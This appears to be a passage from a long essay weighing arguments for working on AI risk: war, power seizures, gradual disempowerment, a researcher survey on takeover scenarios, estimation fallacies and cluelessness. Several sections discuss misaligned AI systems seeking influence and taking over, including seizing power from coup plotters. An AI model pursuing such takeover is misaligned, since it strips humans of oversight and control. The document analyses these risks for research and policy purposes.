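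Whether a loss of control does lasting damage depends on whether people can regain it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets two conditions for permanent disempowerment: people have lost meaningful influence over where civilisation is going, and they have permanently lost every realistic means of getting it back. Delegating decisions does not by itself meet either condition. For example, someone who lets a pension fund choose their investments has given up many decisions but can still move the money. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) likewise allows that humanity might keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI systems.

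The hardest test here is direction, meaning whether we can tell if an action would make the future better or worse. Davidson thinks handing decisions to aligned AI could be very good, since humans are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent. He also thinks refusing to hand them over might be a grave mistake. A rule that a human must approve every decision could keep people in charge, or it could make governments slower and worse. Nobody has a reliable way to tell which kinds of delegation people would later regret.

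### Has any generation chosen its future?

People who warn about gradual disempowerment often say that humanity could "lose control of its future". In a forum post, Garfinkel doubts that humanity has ever had such control. Nobody decided that complex states would arise, that slavery would become common or that social hierarchies would grow stricter. Nor did anyone really choose the modern world. He thinks that as long as there is strong competition or a lot of random drift, no generation gets to choose what comes later.

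Garfinkel suggests three clearer things people might fear. Even the most powerful humans might have unusually little influence over their own lives. Future people might be unusually dissatisfied with the world they live in. Or humanity might miss a rare chance to take control of its future by coordinating and then locking some things in. The first of these can happen without any loss of control over the long run. Garfinkel's example is the film *The Matrix*, in which machines keep humans in a simulation. Those humans may have no less control over the distant future than hunter-gatherers did, but they have far less control over their own lives.

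A commenter on the post replied with a stronger version of the third fear. The commenter argued that humans have never controlled their future, but AI will now take control of it one way or another, so shaping that transition is our "first and last opportunity to take control". The commenter accepted that this is less likely to be true than the claim that AI is one opportunity among several, but thought the stakes would be so high if it were true that people might reasonably work on AI as though it were.

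The reply rebuts the claim that humanity has nothing to lose. Someone who has never had a vote still loses something if the government abolishes the only election they could have voted in. But the reply depends on lock-in and on people using the opportunity well. Garfinkel notes that missing the opportunity is bad only if the generation that took control would have chosen something better than what would have happened anyway.

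### How the three compare

| Argument | What must be true | Would the damage last? | What could people do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| War | AI makes a great-power war more likely, and the war changes something permanent | Probably not, unless it leads to lock-in or an AI takeover | Agree limits on military AI and keep rivals talking in a crisis |
| Seizure of power | AI replaces the people whose help a plotter needs, and a small group controls it | Yes, if the new rulers can also withstand foreign rivals | Train AI to refuse, look for secret loyalties and share access |
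| Gradual loss of control | Institutions stop needing people, and the remaining owners and leaders cannot or will not stop the process | Only if people lose every realistic way to regain influence | Measure human influence and protect it while people still have bargaining power |

The argument about seizures of power is the best of the three. The motive for seizing power is familiar, the effects could last, and some of the work to prevent it is well defined. In one respect it is also better than the argument about misaligned AI, because it doesn't depend on a theory of what goals machines will acquire. War is weaker as a separate argument for longtermists, since most of its long-run importance comes from other catastrophes. The argument about gradual loss of control is the least certain, and several of its most plausible versions also end with power concentrated in a few people.

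Solving misalignment would not by itself prevent any of these outcomes. Garfinkel compares a failure to coordinate on AI with the failure of the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of nuclear weapons, which failed because of politics, not because of how engineers had designed the bomb. Even with perfectly obedient AI, two governments can still go to war and companies can still dismiss all their workers. Honest AI advisers might help people avoid both, but only if those in charge want honest advice and act on it.

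Better alignment could make seizures of power more likely. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* observed that people who attempt such a coup would have to trust AI systems with the means to take over a country, and would have few humans left to keep those systems in check. Misaligned systems could then easily seize power for themselves. A plotter who understands this risk has a good reason not to build a robot army, and reliable alignment methods would remove that reason.

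## Does disagreement about scenarios weaken the case?

AI risk researchers disagree about whether takeover, war, misuse or something else is the most likely way for AI to ruin the future. How much this weakens the whole case for shaping AI depends on exactly what they disagree about. Clarke helped run a survey that measured some of this disagreement.

### The 2020 survey

In August 2020 Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett sent questions to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. The researchers had to suppose that AI had led to an existential catastrophe and then say how probable it was that each of these scenarios was the cause:

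- A single AI system with hostile goals quickly becomes able to dominate the world, as in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*.
- Many systems that learned to seek influence during training bring about a catastrophe, as in the second half of Christiano's essay.
- AI systems pursue what is easy to measure, and humans permanently lose some of their influence over the future, as in the first half.
- Developments in AI lead to a war between humans that ruins the future.
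- Somebody deliberately misuses AI, outside such a war.

The median answer for each of the five scenarios was between 10% and 12.5%. The median for "other scenarios" was 20%, although hardly anyone had written about what those might be.

The researchers disagreed a lot, even though the medians were similar. For each scenario, at least one researcher gave a probability of 70% or more, while nearly two-thirds of the researchers put at least three scenarios at 10% or less. A typical answer was between 9 and 18 percentage points away from the average, depending on the scenario. That distance would have been about 28 points if the researchers had split into six equal camps, each certain of a different answer, so they were divided but not completely polarised. They were also unsure of their answers, with a median confidence of 2 on a scale from 0 (answers picked at random) to 6 (as certain as the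 odds on a fair die).

None of these figures measures how likely a catastrophe is, because the question assumed that one had happened. Someone who thought the chance was one in a million could have given the same answers as someone who thought it was 90%. The researchers also answered a question about the overall risk, but the published summary leaves it out. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, their median estimate was about 10%, and individual estimates ran from 0.1% to 100%. All of them had chosen to work on AI safety or governance, so they were probably more worried than other experts.

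The survey also found that 69% had lowered their estimate for the *Superintelligence* scenario since they entered the field. They may have stopped believing in it, or, as Clarke and his colleagues mention, they may have thought of new scenarios. The estimates are shares of a total, so they fall as scenarios are added. Suppose a researcher knows of three scenarios, each with a 2% chance of happening, and gives each a third of the total. If the researcher then learns of three more that are just as likely, the share of each falls to a sixth, although each of the original three still has a 2% chance of happening.

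Astral Codex Ten adds that researchers were slightly more worried about the dangers closest to their own work. Policy researchers gave more weight to war and misuse, and technical researchers gave more to misaligned systems. People may choose a field because of what worries them, or they may come to worry about what they work on.

### What the scenarios share

Researchers can disagree about which scenario is most likely and still agree about the total risk. For example, one researcher might give war an 11% chance of ruining the future and four other scenarios 1% each, while another gives misaligned AI 11% and the other four, including war, 1% each. They disagree by a factor of eleven about both war and misalignment, but if the scenarios are independent, both should put the chance of at least one catastrophe between 14% and 15%.

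It is more important to know whether the scenarios rest on a common assumption. Suppose first that there are five independent scenarios with a 3% chance each. The chance that at least one of them happens is

1 − 0.97⁵ ≈ 14%.

Now suppose that all five need the same premise to be true, for instance that people will be unable to correct serious mistakes with AI in time. The premise has a 50% chance of being true, and if it is, each scenario has an independent 6% chance. Each scenario still has a 3% chance overall, and the total hardly changes:

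0.5 × (1 − 0.94⁵) ≈ 13%.

In both cases, a critic who completely refutes one scenario lowers the total by only two or three percentage points. But in the second case, a critic who shows that the shared premise has a 10% chance of being true, instead of 50%, lowers the total to 2.7% without having to address any individual scenario.

The three scenarios from Bostrom and Christiano all assume that AI systems will pursue goals their designers did not intend and that people will fail to correct this. The median researcher gave those three a combined share of 50%, so good evidence that alignment is easy would remove about half of that researcher's concern. The other half would remain, because people can fight wars with perfectly obedient machines. Nielsen thinks many people mistakenly dismiss existential risk from AI altogether because they find it implausible that a superintelligence would go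 rogue.

All five scenarios also depend on AI becoming very powerful and its effects being permanent. The general argument relies on the same two premises, so disagreement about war versus misalignment doesn't weaken it, but the doubts about lock-in apply to it in full.

Disagreement among researchers does count against the case in another way. If people who have spent years on a question give the same scenario probabilities ranging from almost nothing to 70%, some of them must be judging it badly. They used the same kind of judgement to estimate the total probability, which is a reason to trust the total less, though it doesn't show whether the total is too high or too low.

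### Where experts part ways

More recent studies suggest that sceptics and worriers mostly disagree about assumptions that the scenarios share. Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, most of them academics, for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) Their answers fell into two clusters. Some saw AI as a controllable tool that will have no goals of its own and that people can always switch off. Others saw it as an uncontrollable agent that will develop a drive to preserve itself. The first view rules out every way an AI system might take over, so people who hold it have no need to compare them.

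Field suggests that much scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the arguments. Only 21% of the experts knew the idea of instrumental convergence well or fairly well, and those who knew it less well were more likely to think that people overstate catastrophic risks. But the correlation was only −0.23, which means that familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. Cause and effect may also run the other way, because people who are already worried have more reason to learn the vocabulary. And when the experts read a short text about AI risk, their opinions barely moved. (Only about one in ten of those invited took part, so the percentages may not hold for AI experts in general.)

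In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) studied what guests on Lex Fridman's podcast had said about AI over eight years. They used language models to break each guest's reasoning into premises, then compared optimists with pessimists in pairs to find where each pair's reasoning first conflicted. On existential risk, about 40% of these conflicts were about cause and effect, 26% about forecasts, 19% about present facts and 11% about values.

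One of the pairs was Yann LeCun, a leading AI researcher who thinks the risks are manageable, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can control a superintelligence forever. Both regard human extinction as unacceptable, and they agree about what AI can do today. They disagree about whether its abilities will grow slowly enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether people could recover from a serious failure. Like the shared premises in the example above, these two questions affect many scenarios at once. If LeCun is right about both, nearly every AI takeover scenario becomes much less likely.

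Podcast guests are not a representative sample, and the reasons they give in public may not be the ones that convinced them. But Koçak and colleagues point out that an earlier project, in which opposing experts worked together for months, also traced the dispute to forecasts and causes rather than values. By the end, the two sides had hardly moved closer.

### Do many stages make an estimate too low?

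Eliezer Yudkowsky uses the term "multiple-stage fallacy" for making almost any event look improbable by splitting it into many stages, giving each a moderate probability and multiplying. Nate Soares, who works with Yudkowsky, thinks Carlsmith's estimate of about 5% for AI takeover suffers from this fallacy.

Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, observes that people who want to seem reasonably uncertain will give each stage a probability of around one-half. With *n* stages, the product is then about

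1 / 2ⁿ,

which is 12.5% for three stages and 1.6% for six. Carlsmith used a version with three premises and a version with six, and his 5% falls between those two numbers. Soares worries that it reflects the format more than the facts about AI. His own estimates show a similar effect. He got 77% with three premises and 69% with six, and he suspected that even the 77% was too low.

Multiplying stages is not a mistake in itself. It is always true that

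P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B).

Once A and B have happened, it is a mistake to give C nearly the same probability it had at the outset. Someone who correctly predicted two surprising things probably understands something you do not, so their third prediction deserves more trust.

An invented example shows how large the error can be. Suppose there is an 80% chance that optimists are right about AI, in which case each of three dangerous steps has a 20% chance of happening. There is a 20% chance that pessimists are right, in which case each step has a 90% chance. Before anything has happened, each step has a 34% chance. Multiplying 34% by itself three times gives about 4%. But the correct answer is

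0.8 × 0.2³ + 0.2 × 0.9³ ≈ 15%.

Once the first two steps have happened, the pessimists are probably right, and the chance of the third step is 78%, not 34%.

Carlsmith agreed with part of this. He had been thinking of revising his estimates to reflect a closer link between worlds where AI does a trillion dollars of damage and worlds where humans lose power completely. But he replied that some claims do require many things to go a certain way. For example, if someone predicts that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, it is right to multiply the probabilities. He also thinks three premises are about the minimum for AI takeover: advanced AI has to arrive, aligning it has to be difficult, and people have to fail to align it.

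Soares's remedy is to list what survival would require as well. For example, humanity might need at least twenty years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a competent research culture. If these have probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which Soares offers only as an illustration, the chance of survival is 22.5%. Adding Carlsmith's 5% for catastrophe gives only 27.5%. Since humanity either survives or does not, at least one of the calculations must leave out a great deal.

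I think we can see which one leaves out more.

Carlsmith points out that humanity might survive with less than twenty years to prepare, or a mediocre research culture might solve an easy problem. By contrast, it is hard to describe an AI takeover in which AI systems never do serious damage or humans never lose power.

The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne use two premises, that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that if they do, they will destroy humanity. Vredenburgh describes their approach as assuming that powerful AI will destroy humanity and then looking for ways in which something might save it. Optimists then have to provide the detailed stories. This starting point is a useful check on Carlsmith's, but it is no more neutral, because people tend to keep their initial assumptions unless something changes their minds.

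Soares is right that Carlsmith's method can produce figures that are too low, and anyone who uses it should ask how accepting each premise would change their confidence in the next. This doesn't show that the true figure is near 77%, because Soares reached that number by giving each premise a high probability, and those probabilities need their own defence.

### Do many scenarios make an estimate too high?

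The opposite error is just as easy to make. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy*, a short forum post, points out that if someone lists many ways an event could happen and slightly overestimates the probability of each, the total will be far too high. The post notes that people rarely add up the probabilities explicitly. More often they just call the case for AI risk "disjunctive", meaning that any one of many scenarios would be enough, and leave the listener to imagine a large total.

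Suppose there are twenty independent scenarios, each with a true probability of 0.5%. The chance that at least one happens is about 10%. Someone who estimates each at 2% would put that chance at about 33%. Few people could tell a 0.5% risk from a 2% risk by thinking about it, so the errors in the individual estimates would be easy to miss.

Long lists also tend to count the same catastrophe more than once. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* treats misalignment, misuse, careless organisations and competition as separate pathways, but stresses that they can overlap and influence one another, so anyone combining their probabilities must allow for this. If a war leads a government to release an untested system that then takes over, that single catastrophe could be listed under both war and misalignment.

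Both errors shrink if people estimate the shared premises once and then ask how likely it is that at least one route leads to catastrophe if those premises are true. Carlsmith's argument works roughly like this, since it doesn't specify how AI systems would take power. He admits that it leaves out a few routes, such as a company releasing a dangerous system by accident, but doubts that they make up close to half of the risk.

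AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* describes such numbers as speculation made to look like measurement. That criticism would be fair if a government restricted AI because a survey's median was 10% rather than 5%. But arithmetic can be informative even if the inputs are guesses. It shows, for example, that refuting one scenario out of five changes the total only a little, while evidence about a shared premise can change it severalfold.

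### Risks that are hard to analyse

Garfinkel has suggested an uncomfortable explanation for why people who study existential risks worry so much about AI. When they first hear of a threat to humanity, they might reasonably give it a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe. In most cases, investigating it thoroughly would make them less worried. But they can only do this for some risks, so they stay worried about the rest.

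Suppose that fully investigating any such risk has a 90% chance of lowering the estimate from 10% to 1%, and a 10% chance of raising it to 91%, so that the average stays at 10%. If scientists investigate ten such risks, they will probably be able to stop worrying about nine. An eleventh risk that nobody knows how to investigate stays at 10% and so ends up near the top of the list, even though it started out no more dangerous than the others.

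Climate scientists have models they can test, and records of how people and other species coped with earlier changes in temperature. When Garfinkel wrote, people assessing the risk from misaligned AI had to rely instead on loose analogies, abstract arguments, the behaviour of simple game-playing systems and the one example of human evolution. Ord himself called the case for AI risk the most speculative of those for any major risk in his book. Researchers now have much better evidence about how AI agents behave, but still none about whether anyone could stop a system more capable than its makers.

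Garfinkel does not conclude that the worry is irrational. Someone who thinks they would probably stop worrying if they understood AI better can still be right to worry more about AI than about risks they do understand, because they can't rule out the one-in-ten case. But his explanation does mean that AI's high place on the list is weak evidence that AI is unusually dangerous. It also strengthens the case for research that would settle the matter, and so either reveal an emergency or free people to work on something else.

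When there is little evidence, people's conclusions depend heavily on their starting points. Some ask how the world would look different if AI were *not* going to kill everyone, as if the risk were high until proven otherwise. Others, including Garfinkel, start with a low estimate and wait for arguments to raise it. Suppose both sides see evidence that is five times as likely if AI is dangerous as if it is safe. Someone who began at 50% moves to 83%, and someone who began at 1% moves to about 5%. They still disagree enormously, even though they reacted to the evidence in the same way. This may partly explain why months of discussion between experts achieved so little.

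The argument for a very low estimate may be wrong. Suppose an analysis puts the risk at 0.1%, but there is a 10% chance that the analysis is seriously flawed, in which case the risk would be 10%. The overall risk is then about 1.1%, nearly all of it from the possibility of a flaw. The same doubt should lower very high estimates, since the reasoning behind an estimate of 77% may also be flawed.

### When the reasons change

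In 2018, Garfinkel warned of "justification drift", in which people's reasons for being interested in AI change but their interest does not. He saw several reasons it could go unnoticed. AI is more fun to talk about than most causes, and an interest in it had become part of the community's culture. Sceptical AI researchers seldom wrote replies, and sceptics from outside the field worried about sounding ignorant. People could not learn from results either, because nobody will know for a long time whether work on the distant future has succeeded.

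The fall in support for the *Superintelligence* scenario looks like a case of this. In *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, Garfinkel attributes the change partly to new criticisms, such as an influential 2018 post by Christiano against the idea of a sudden jump in AI's abilities. But he sees no reason why somebody could not have written that post in the mid-2000s. He feels that "something went wrong, epistemically", though he is not sure what.

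Comments on *A shift in arguments for AI risk* offer more innocent explanations. One commenter suggested that the community may have changed more than its members did, since people who feared that governments or criminals would misuse AI existed in 2010 but were not yet part of it. Another had the impression that many early supporters never thought a sudden jump was likely, only likely enough to prepare for. A third wrote that the most motivating argument was the general one, that AI will have a huge impact and it is worth trying to make that impact good. People in any of these positions could have stayed interested in AI without a new reason when the argument about a sudden jump lost support.

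An individual can check whether their estimate of the risk depends on the arguments they give for it. Suppose someone put the risk at 20%, and half of that came from the argument about a sudden jump. When they gave up that argument, their estimate should have fallen to about 10%. It should have risen again only if they then met a new argument that would also have impressed someone with no previous interest in AI. If it stayed at 20% throughout, it probably didn't depend on the arguments.

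## Can we know whether work on AI helps or harms the long run?

Someone with good reasons to think AI is dangerous may still not know what to do about it. An action that makes one disaster less likely can make another more likely, and nobody alive today will see its long-run results. People are clueless about an action if they have no grounds to say whether its total long-run effects are good or bad. This can be true even if the effects last forever, so cluelessness is a different problem from washing out, in which the effects fade.

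### Two kinds of cluelessness

In *Cluelessness*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves distinguishes a harmless kind of cluelessness from a troubling one. Helping an old lady across the road illustrates the harmless kind. When you stop to help her, you delay other people by a few seconds. Some of them will conceive a child that day, and a few seconds are enough to change which child it is. Everything that child and its descendants do will depend partly on your having stopped, and those effects will almost certainly matter more than one person's safe crossing.

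It is tempting to think that so many good and bad effects must cancel out, but Greaves shows that they probably won't. If each effect adds or subtracts one unit at random, the total after n effects is, on average, about

√(2n / π)

units away from zero. That is about 80 units after 10,000 effects and 800 after a million. So the chance that helping the old lady turns out best is close to 50%.

This gives you no reason to leave her at the kerb. For every story in which helping her leads to a murderous dictator in the next century, there is an equally plausible one in which *not* helping her does. The unknown effects cancel out in expectation, though not in fact, so the good you can foresee is enough to decide. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness.

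The reasoning relies on giving equal probabilities to possibilities when there is no evidence to favour any of them, and that rule can lead to contradictions. If you know only that a book has a cover of a single colour, you might give "red" and "not red" 50% each. But if you list ten colours, red gets 10%. Greaves replies that this shows only that the rule doesn't work everywhere, and that doctors rely on something like it when they interpret medical trials. (*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that her distinction fails and that the simple cases are a problem too.)

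In complex cluelessness, the troubling kind, we have particular reasons to expect one action to have much better long-run effects, different reasons to expect the same of the alternative, and no clear way to weigh them against each other. Greaves's example is a charity that gives out bednets to prevent malaria. Saving children's lives may increase the population, or it may lead parents to have fewer children. A larger population could strain the environment, or it could produce more inventions. There are serious arguments for each of these claims, and nothing suggests that they balance exactly.

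### When an expected value is a range

Greaves suggests that people in this position should not settle on a single probability. They could instead use the set of all probabilities that their evidence doesn't rule out, which philosophers call imprecise probabilities.

Suppose a campaign persuades AI companies in one country to slow down. If other countries follow, the future is 10 units better. If a less careful country takes the lead instead, the future is 15 units worse. With p as the probability that the others follow, the campaign's expected value is

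10p − 15(1 − p) = 25p − 15.

The campaign is worth running if p is above 60%, so someone who puts p at 65% should support it. But if the evidence is compatible with any p from 50% to 80%, the expected value could be anywhere from −2.5 to +5, and we can't tell from the calculation whether the campaign is a good idea.

This differs from a tie. If running the campaign and doing nothing were equally good, any small extra benefit would decide between them. Here, one extra unit of certain good only moves the range to between −1.5 and +6, which still includes zero.

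In *Maximal cluelessness*, Mogensen (2019) works out what follows from combining such ranges with the maximality rule, which says to prefer one action to another only if it has the higher expected value on *every* probability in the range. He compares a charity that provides bednets with the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which once arranged for a boy who had had leukaemia to spend a day as Batman's sidekick. The average wish costs about $7,500. GiveWell, which evaluates charities, estimated in 2018 that bednets save a young child's life for about $4,500.

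The choice seems easy until the distant future comes in. On Nick Bostrom's figures for how many people might one day live, even a tiny change in the risk of extinction matters more than any number of children saved today. Bednets must affect that risk slightly, through population, growth and technology, but nobody knows in which direction. So Mogensen concludes that a perfectly impartial donor who follows the maximality rule need not prefer the bednets. (The donor need not prefer Batman either.)

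Mogensen doubts that work aimed directly at the long-run future does better. Nobody can observe whether such work succeeds, so its supporters have to rely on intuition, which has a poor record where people have tested it.

The maximality rule has a serious flaw, which Mogensen acknowledges. Suppose the chance of rain could be anything from 10% to 80%. One bet pays you $15 if it stays dry and costs you $10 if it rains. A second bet pays you $15 if it rains and costs you $10 if it stays dry. Each bet has a negative expected value at some probabilities in that range, so the rule lets you refuse both, although taking both guarantees you $5. Mogensen doesn't insist that the rule is correct, and is even inclined to believe the usual recommendations about where to give. The difficulty is finding a theory that supports them without assuming more knowledge than anyone has.

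### Outcomes nobody has thought of

Anthony DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, extends the problem from outcomes that people cannot weigh to outcomes that they have not imagined, and calls this unawareness. People know some possibilities only as vague headings, such as "misaligned AI takes over", which could describe anything from a universe full of paperclips to one in which humans keep 1% of it. Other possibilities have never occurred to anyone.

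DiGiovanni argues that we can't assume unimagined possibilities cancel out in the way they do when you help someone across the road, because the possibilities we discover are evidence about those we haven't. Suppose you campaign for people to take the welfare of AI systems seriously, and then realise that public sympathy might help misaligned systems take over. That is a reason to think that other unwelcome possibilities remain undiscovered. But you may have found this one only because you enjoy looking for flaws, in which case it is much weaker evidence. Nobody knows how far to adjust, and an adjustment of exactly zero is as arbitrary as any other.

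DiGiovanni's main example is AI control, research on stopping AI systems from doing harm even if they are misaligned. The table shows one set of guesses about how such work might change the chances of four futures, and two opinions about how good each would be.

| Who or what shapes the future | Change in probability (percentage points) | Value if benevolent humans do very well | Value if they do badly |
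|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems that have disempowered humans | −2.0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Fairly benevolent humans | +1.0 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Fairly malevolent humans | +0.1 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Anything else | +0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| **Expected effect of the work** | | **+0.0058** | **−0.0122** |

In both cases the work makes an AI takeover less likely. Whether it improves the future depends on how much better benevolent humans would be than the AI systems they replace. DiGiovanni admits that the numbers are made up, and says that nobody has grounds for more precise ones.

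Many readers will reject the last column because it makes a future under benevolent humans less than a third as good as one under AI systems that took power from them. But the expected effect is still negative, at −0.0042, if the human future is worth 1.0 and the AI future 0.7. The human future has to be worth about 1.42, or twice as much as the AI future, for the expected effect to reach zero. This is because nearly half of the probability taken away from AI takeover goes to "anything else", which might mean a war that destroys civilisation. So the result depends as much on what replaces a takeover as on how bad the takeover would be.

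In a passage DiGiovanni quotes, Greaves and MacAskill reply that no reasonable set of probabilities includes one on which work on AI risk saves as little as one life per $100,000. They may be right about the size of the benefit if the work goes as planned, but DiGiovanni objects that they underestimate how often it might not.

### The general argument has no direction

DiGiovanni separates two things that people need to know before they act: that one outcome is better than another, and that their action will make the better outcome more likely without doing greater harm elsewhere. The general argument for shaping AI, as Clarke states it, establishes neither. Its conclusion is that the outcome matters enormously, which makes a push in the wrong direction more harmful.

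The same difficulty affects MacAskill's claim that events this century will greatly narrow the range of possible futures, because narrowing the range doesn't necessarily improve the future. Suppose the future is equally likely to be worth 0 or 100, and a treaty would guarantee a future worth 40. The treaty would remove all the variance but lower the expected value from 50 to 40.

MacAskill's mechanisms for lasting influence could help or harm the long run. If people stopped ageing, a tyrant could rule for ever, but people who lived for thousands of years might also learn from their mistakes and become much wiser. A treaty that divided up space now could prevent a scramble for territory, or it could lock in rules before anyone understood what good rules would be. MacAskill gives good reasons to think that such choices could last, but much weaker reasons to think that anyone today knows which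 choices to make.

A defender of the general argument can correctly answer that we should obviously avoid some outcomes, since hardly anyone wants extinction or a permanent tyranny. But giving this answer means starting to make specific arguments.

### A named disaster can still backfire

A specific argument gives more guidance than a general one about whether work helps or harms, because it identifies an outcome to avoid. But it doesn't settle whether a given piece of work makes that outcome less likely. Research on controlling AI systems could make companies complacent, leading them to release systems they would otherwise have held back. It could also make AI more useful, and so more profitable to develop quickly. Even if the research succeeded completely, it could give more power to whoever controls the systems, and they might misuse it.

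People who worry about AI already disagree about whether some of their own past work did harm. Safety researchers helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards the answers people prefer when they compare several. OpenAI then used the method to build ChatGPT. Critics say this turned an unreliable research tool into a product and helped set off a commercial race. Christiano, who helped invent the method, has argued that it did more good than harm, partly because companies would soon have found it anyway. Neither side can check what would have happened without it.

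People disagree in a similar way about safety-minded AI companies. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic with safety as a central aim. Supporters think that a careful company with leading models can do better safety research and influence the rest of the industry, whereas critics think Anthropic has added another competitor to the race. The researcher Jesse Clifton uses this kind of choice as an example in comments published in *Results* (Aldred and Tremlett 2026). In the example, staying at a relatively responsible AI company might be best on one reasonable set of probabilities and terrible on another, on which it would be better to leave and campaign for a pause.

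Even measuring AI's dangers can increase them. Anthropic cut evidence from METR's assessment partly to avoid speeding up its rivals, and outsiders cannot tell whether publishing it would have done more harm than good.

These disputes are narrower than the ones about bednets and the distant future. Whether a training method brought forward a product by six months or three years is a factual question that people can investigate using sales figures, internal documents and the memories of those involved. This evidence can show that some kinds of work have backfired less than others, though no one can show anything comparable about shaping AI in general, and it doesn't settle how much six months matter to people a thousand years from now.

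### Keeping options open

One natural response to not knowing is to learn more before doing anything irreversible. *A challenge to Premise 1 of the unawareness argument* (2026) notes that, by DiGiovanni's standard, an action is good if a better-informed version of ourselves would choose it. The paper argues that people can reach the same verdict indirectly.

The campaign to slow AI down shows why this is attractive. Suppose a study costing one unit would reveal in advance whether other countries would follow. The campaigners would then go ahead only if others would follow, so the study and campaign together are worth 10p − 1, or between +4 and +7. That whole range is positive, whereas the range for the campaign alone was −2.5 to +5. Imprecise probabilities therefore do not always leave us unable to decide.

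But the study has to be harmless. If it might also give a rival government ideas, and the expected side effects could range from −8 to +2, the plan's range becomes −4 to +9 and includes zero again. DiGiovanni thinks real attempts to save money or do research have side effects of this sort. The opportunity also has to last until the answer arrives, which is doubtful if AI is advancing quickly. Keeping options open isn't guaranteed to be safe, but it is still better supported than most alternatives, because a study usually has smaller side effects than a treaty.

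### Acting on a best guess

Others think that people should choose the most reasonable probability and act on it, because everyone has to do something and even doing nothing has unknown effects on the distant future. *Cluelessness* (DiGiovanni 2026) answers that being forced to choose doesn't give anyone a reason to choose one option over another. A person forced to guess a stranger's middle name will say something, but shouldn't bet much on it.

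This answer may apply too widely. Greaves observes that when we decide which job to take, whether to have children or even whether to give up caffeine, there are also reasons on both sides that nobody knows how to weigh. Most people make such decisions without much distress, and we would think something was wrong with anyone who could not. Jim Buhler, in *The Train to Arbitraryland* (2026), asks where trustworthy best guesses end and arbitrary ones begin. DiGiovanni thinks best guesses stop being trustworthy when they depend on arbitrary choices about missing details, and that guesses about the good of everyone who will ever live are far past that point. That seems right for some questions about the distant future, but less clear for a question such as whether a particular test will catch a dangerous model.

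In August 2026 a competition for critiques of DiGiovanni's argument drew 76 essays. The winner, Elliott Thornley, argued that even people with imprecise probabilities can rule out many options. Suppose they cannot decide between two sets of probabilities. Speeding AI up is worth +10 on the first set and −10 on the second, pausing it is worth −10 and +10, and a compromise is worth −1 on both. Neither speeding up nor pausing beats the compromise on both sets. But tossing a coin to choose between speeding up and pausing is worth 0 on both, so it beats the compromise, and people who accept the maximality rule have a reason to reject the compromise.

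Thornley's argument eliminates some bad options but does not choose between speeding up and pausing, which is the question that divides people who worry about AI. Magnus Vinding's essay, which shared second place, offers more help with that. Vinding objects that a single outlying probability can overturn a preference under the maximality rule, and suggests measuring how strongly the evidence favours an action. One of his measures takes the difference between the midpoints of two ranges and divides it by the sum of half their widths. The campaign's range of −2.5 to +5 has a midpoint of 1.25 and half its width is 3.75, so the campaign scores

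1.25 / 3.75 ≈ 0.33

against doing nothing. A score above 1 would mean that the whole range was positive. This captures the sensible thought that the evidence favours the campaign, though not by much. Clifton, who was one of the judges, objects that the edges of such ranges are hopelessly unclear, so the score is too.

According to Aldred and Tremlett, the competition did not significantly change the minds of its judges, Clifton, Mogensen and DiGiovanni, who had all defended some version of the problem. Acting on a best guess remains reasonable, since nobody has shown that rational people must use the maximality rule. But if a few arbitrary numbers determine whether the best guess is that work on AI helps or harms, that guess cannot support the claim that shaping AI is *far* more valuable than everything else.

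### The case from people alive today

The remaining reply is to justify work on AI without appealing to the distant future. DiGiovanni accepts that cluelessness affects only very far-reaching concerns, and that people can still be guided by compassion, honesty or the needs of those around them. If AI might kill most people in the next few decades, people have reason to prevent that even if they can't predict the effects thousands of years from now.

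In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley apply standard cost-benefit analysis to the United States government's spending on preventing catastrophes. They consider catastrophes that kill at least 5 billion people, caused by nuclear war, engineered pandemics or AI. Using estimates by Toby Ord, they put the risk at about 17% over the next century and 1.85% over the next decade. This implies that an American alive today has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

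They then propose a set of precautions costing less than $400 billion over the decade and assume that these would cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points. On average this saves about 181,500 American lives. The US Department of Transportation's lowest figure for the value of saving a life is $7 million. If all the benefit comes after ten years, and the government discounts it by 7% a year, it is worth

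181,500 × $7 million / 1.07¹⁰ ≈ $646 billion.

About 80% of the years of life saved go to people already alive, so the benefit to them alone is $517 billion, more than the total cost.

AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion of the spending. On the same assumptions, and counting only the benefits to living Americans, that part pays for itself if it lowers the risk by about 0.002 percentage points, or one in 50,000. Even someone who thinks Ord's estimate of AI risk is ten times too high could accept that it lowers the risk by that much.

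The weak point is the assumed reduction in risk. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking readers to imagine a thousand versions of the world and agree that the precautions would prevent a catastrophe in at least one. This relies on judgement rather than measurement, and for AI it assumes that the work would help. If safety research speeds up a dangerous race, it could increase the risk. The analysis still makes the question much easier, because it covers only the next ten years and doesn't require comparing whole civilisations. At a discount rate of 7%, a death a century from now counts for less than an eight-hundredth of a death today, so the effects that cause the worst cluelessness almost disappear. But an impartial longtermist cannot choose to disregard those effects.

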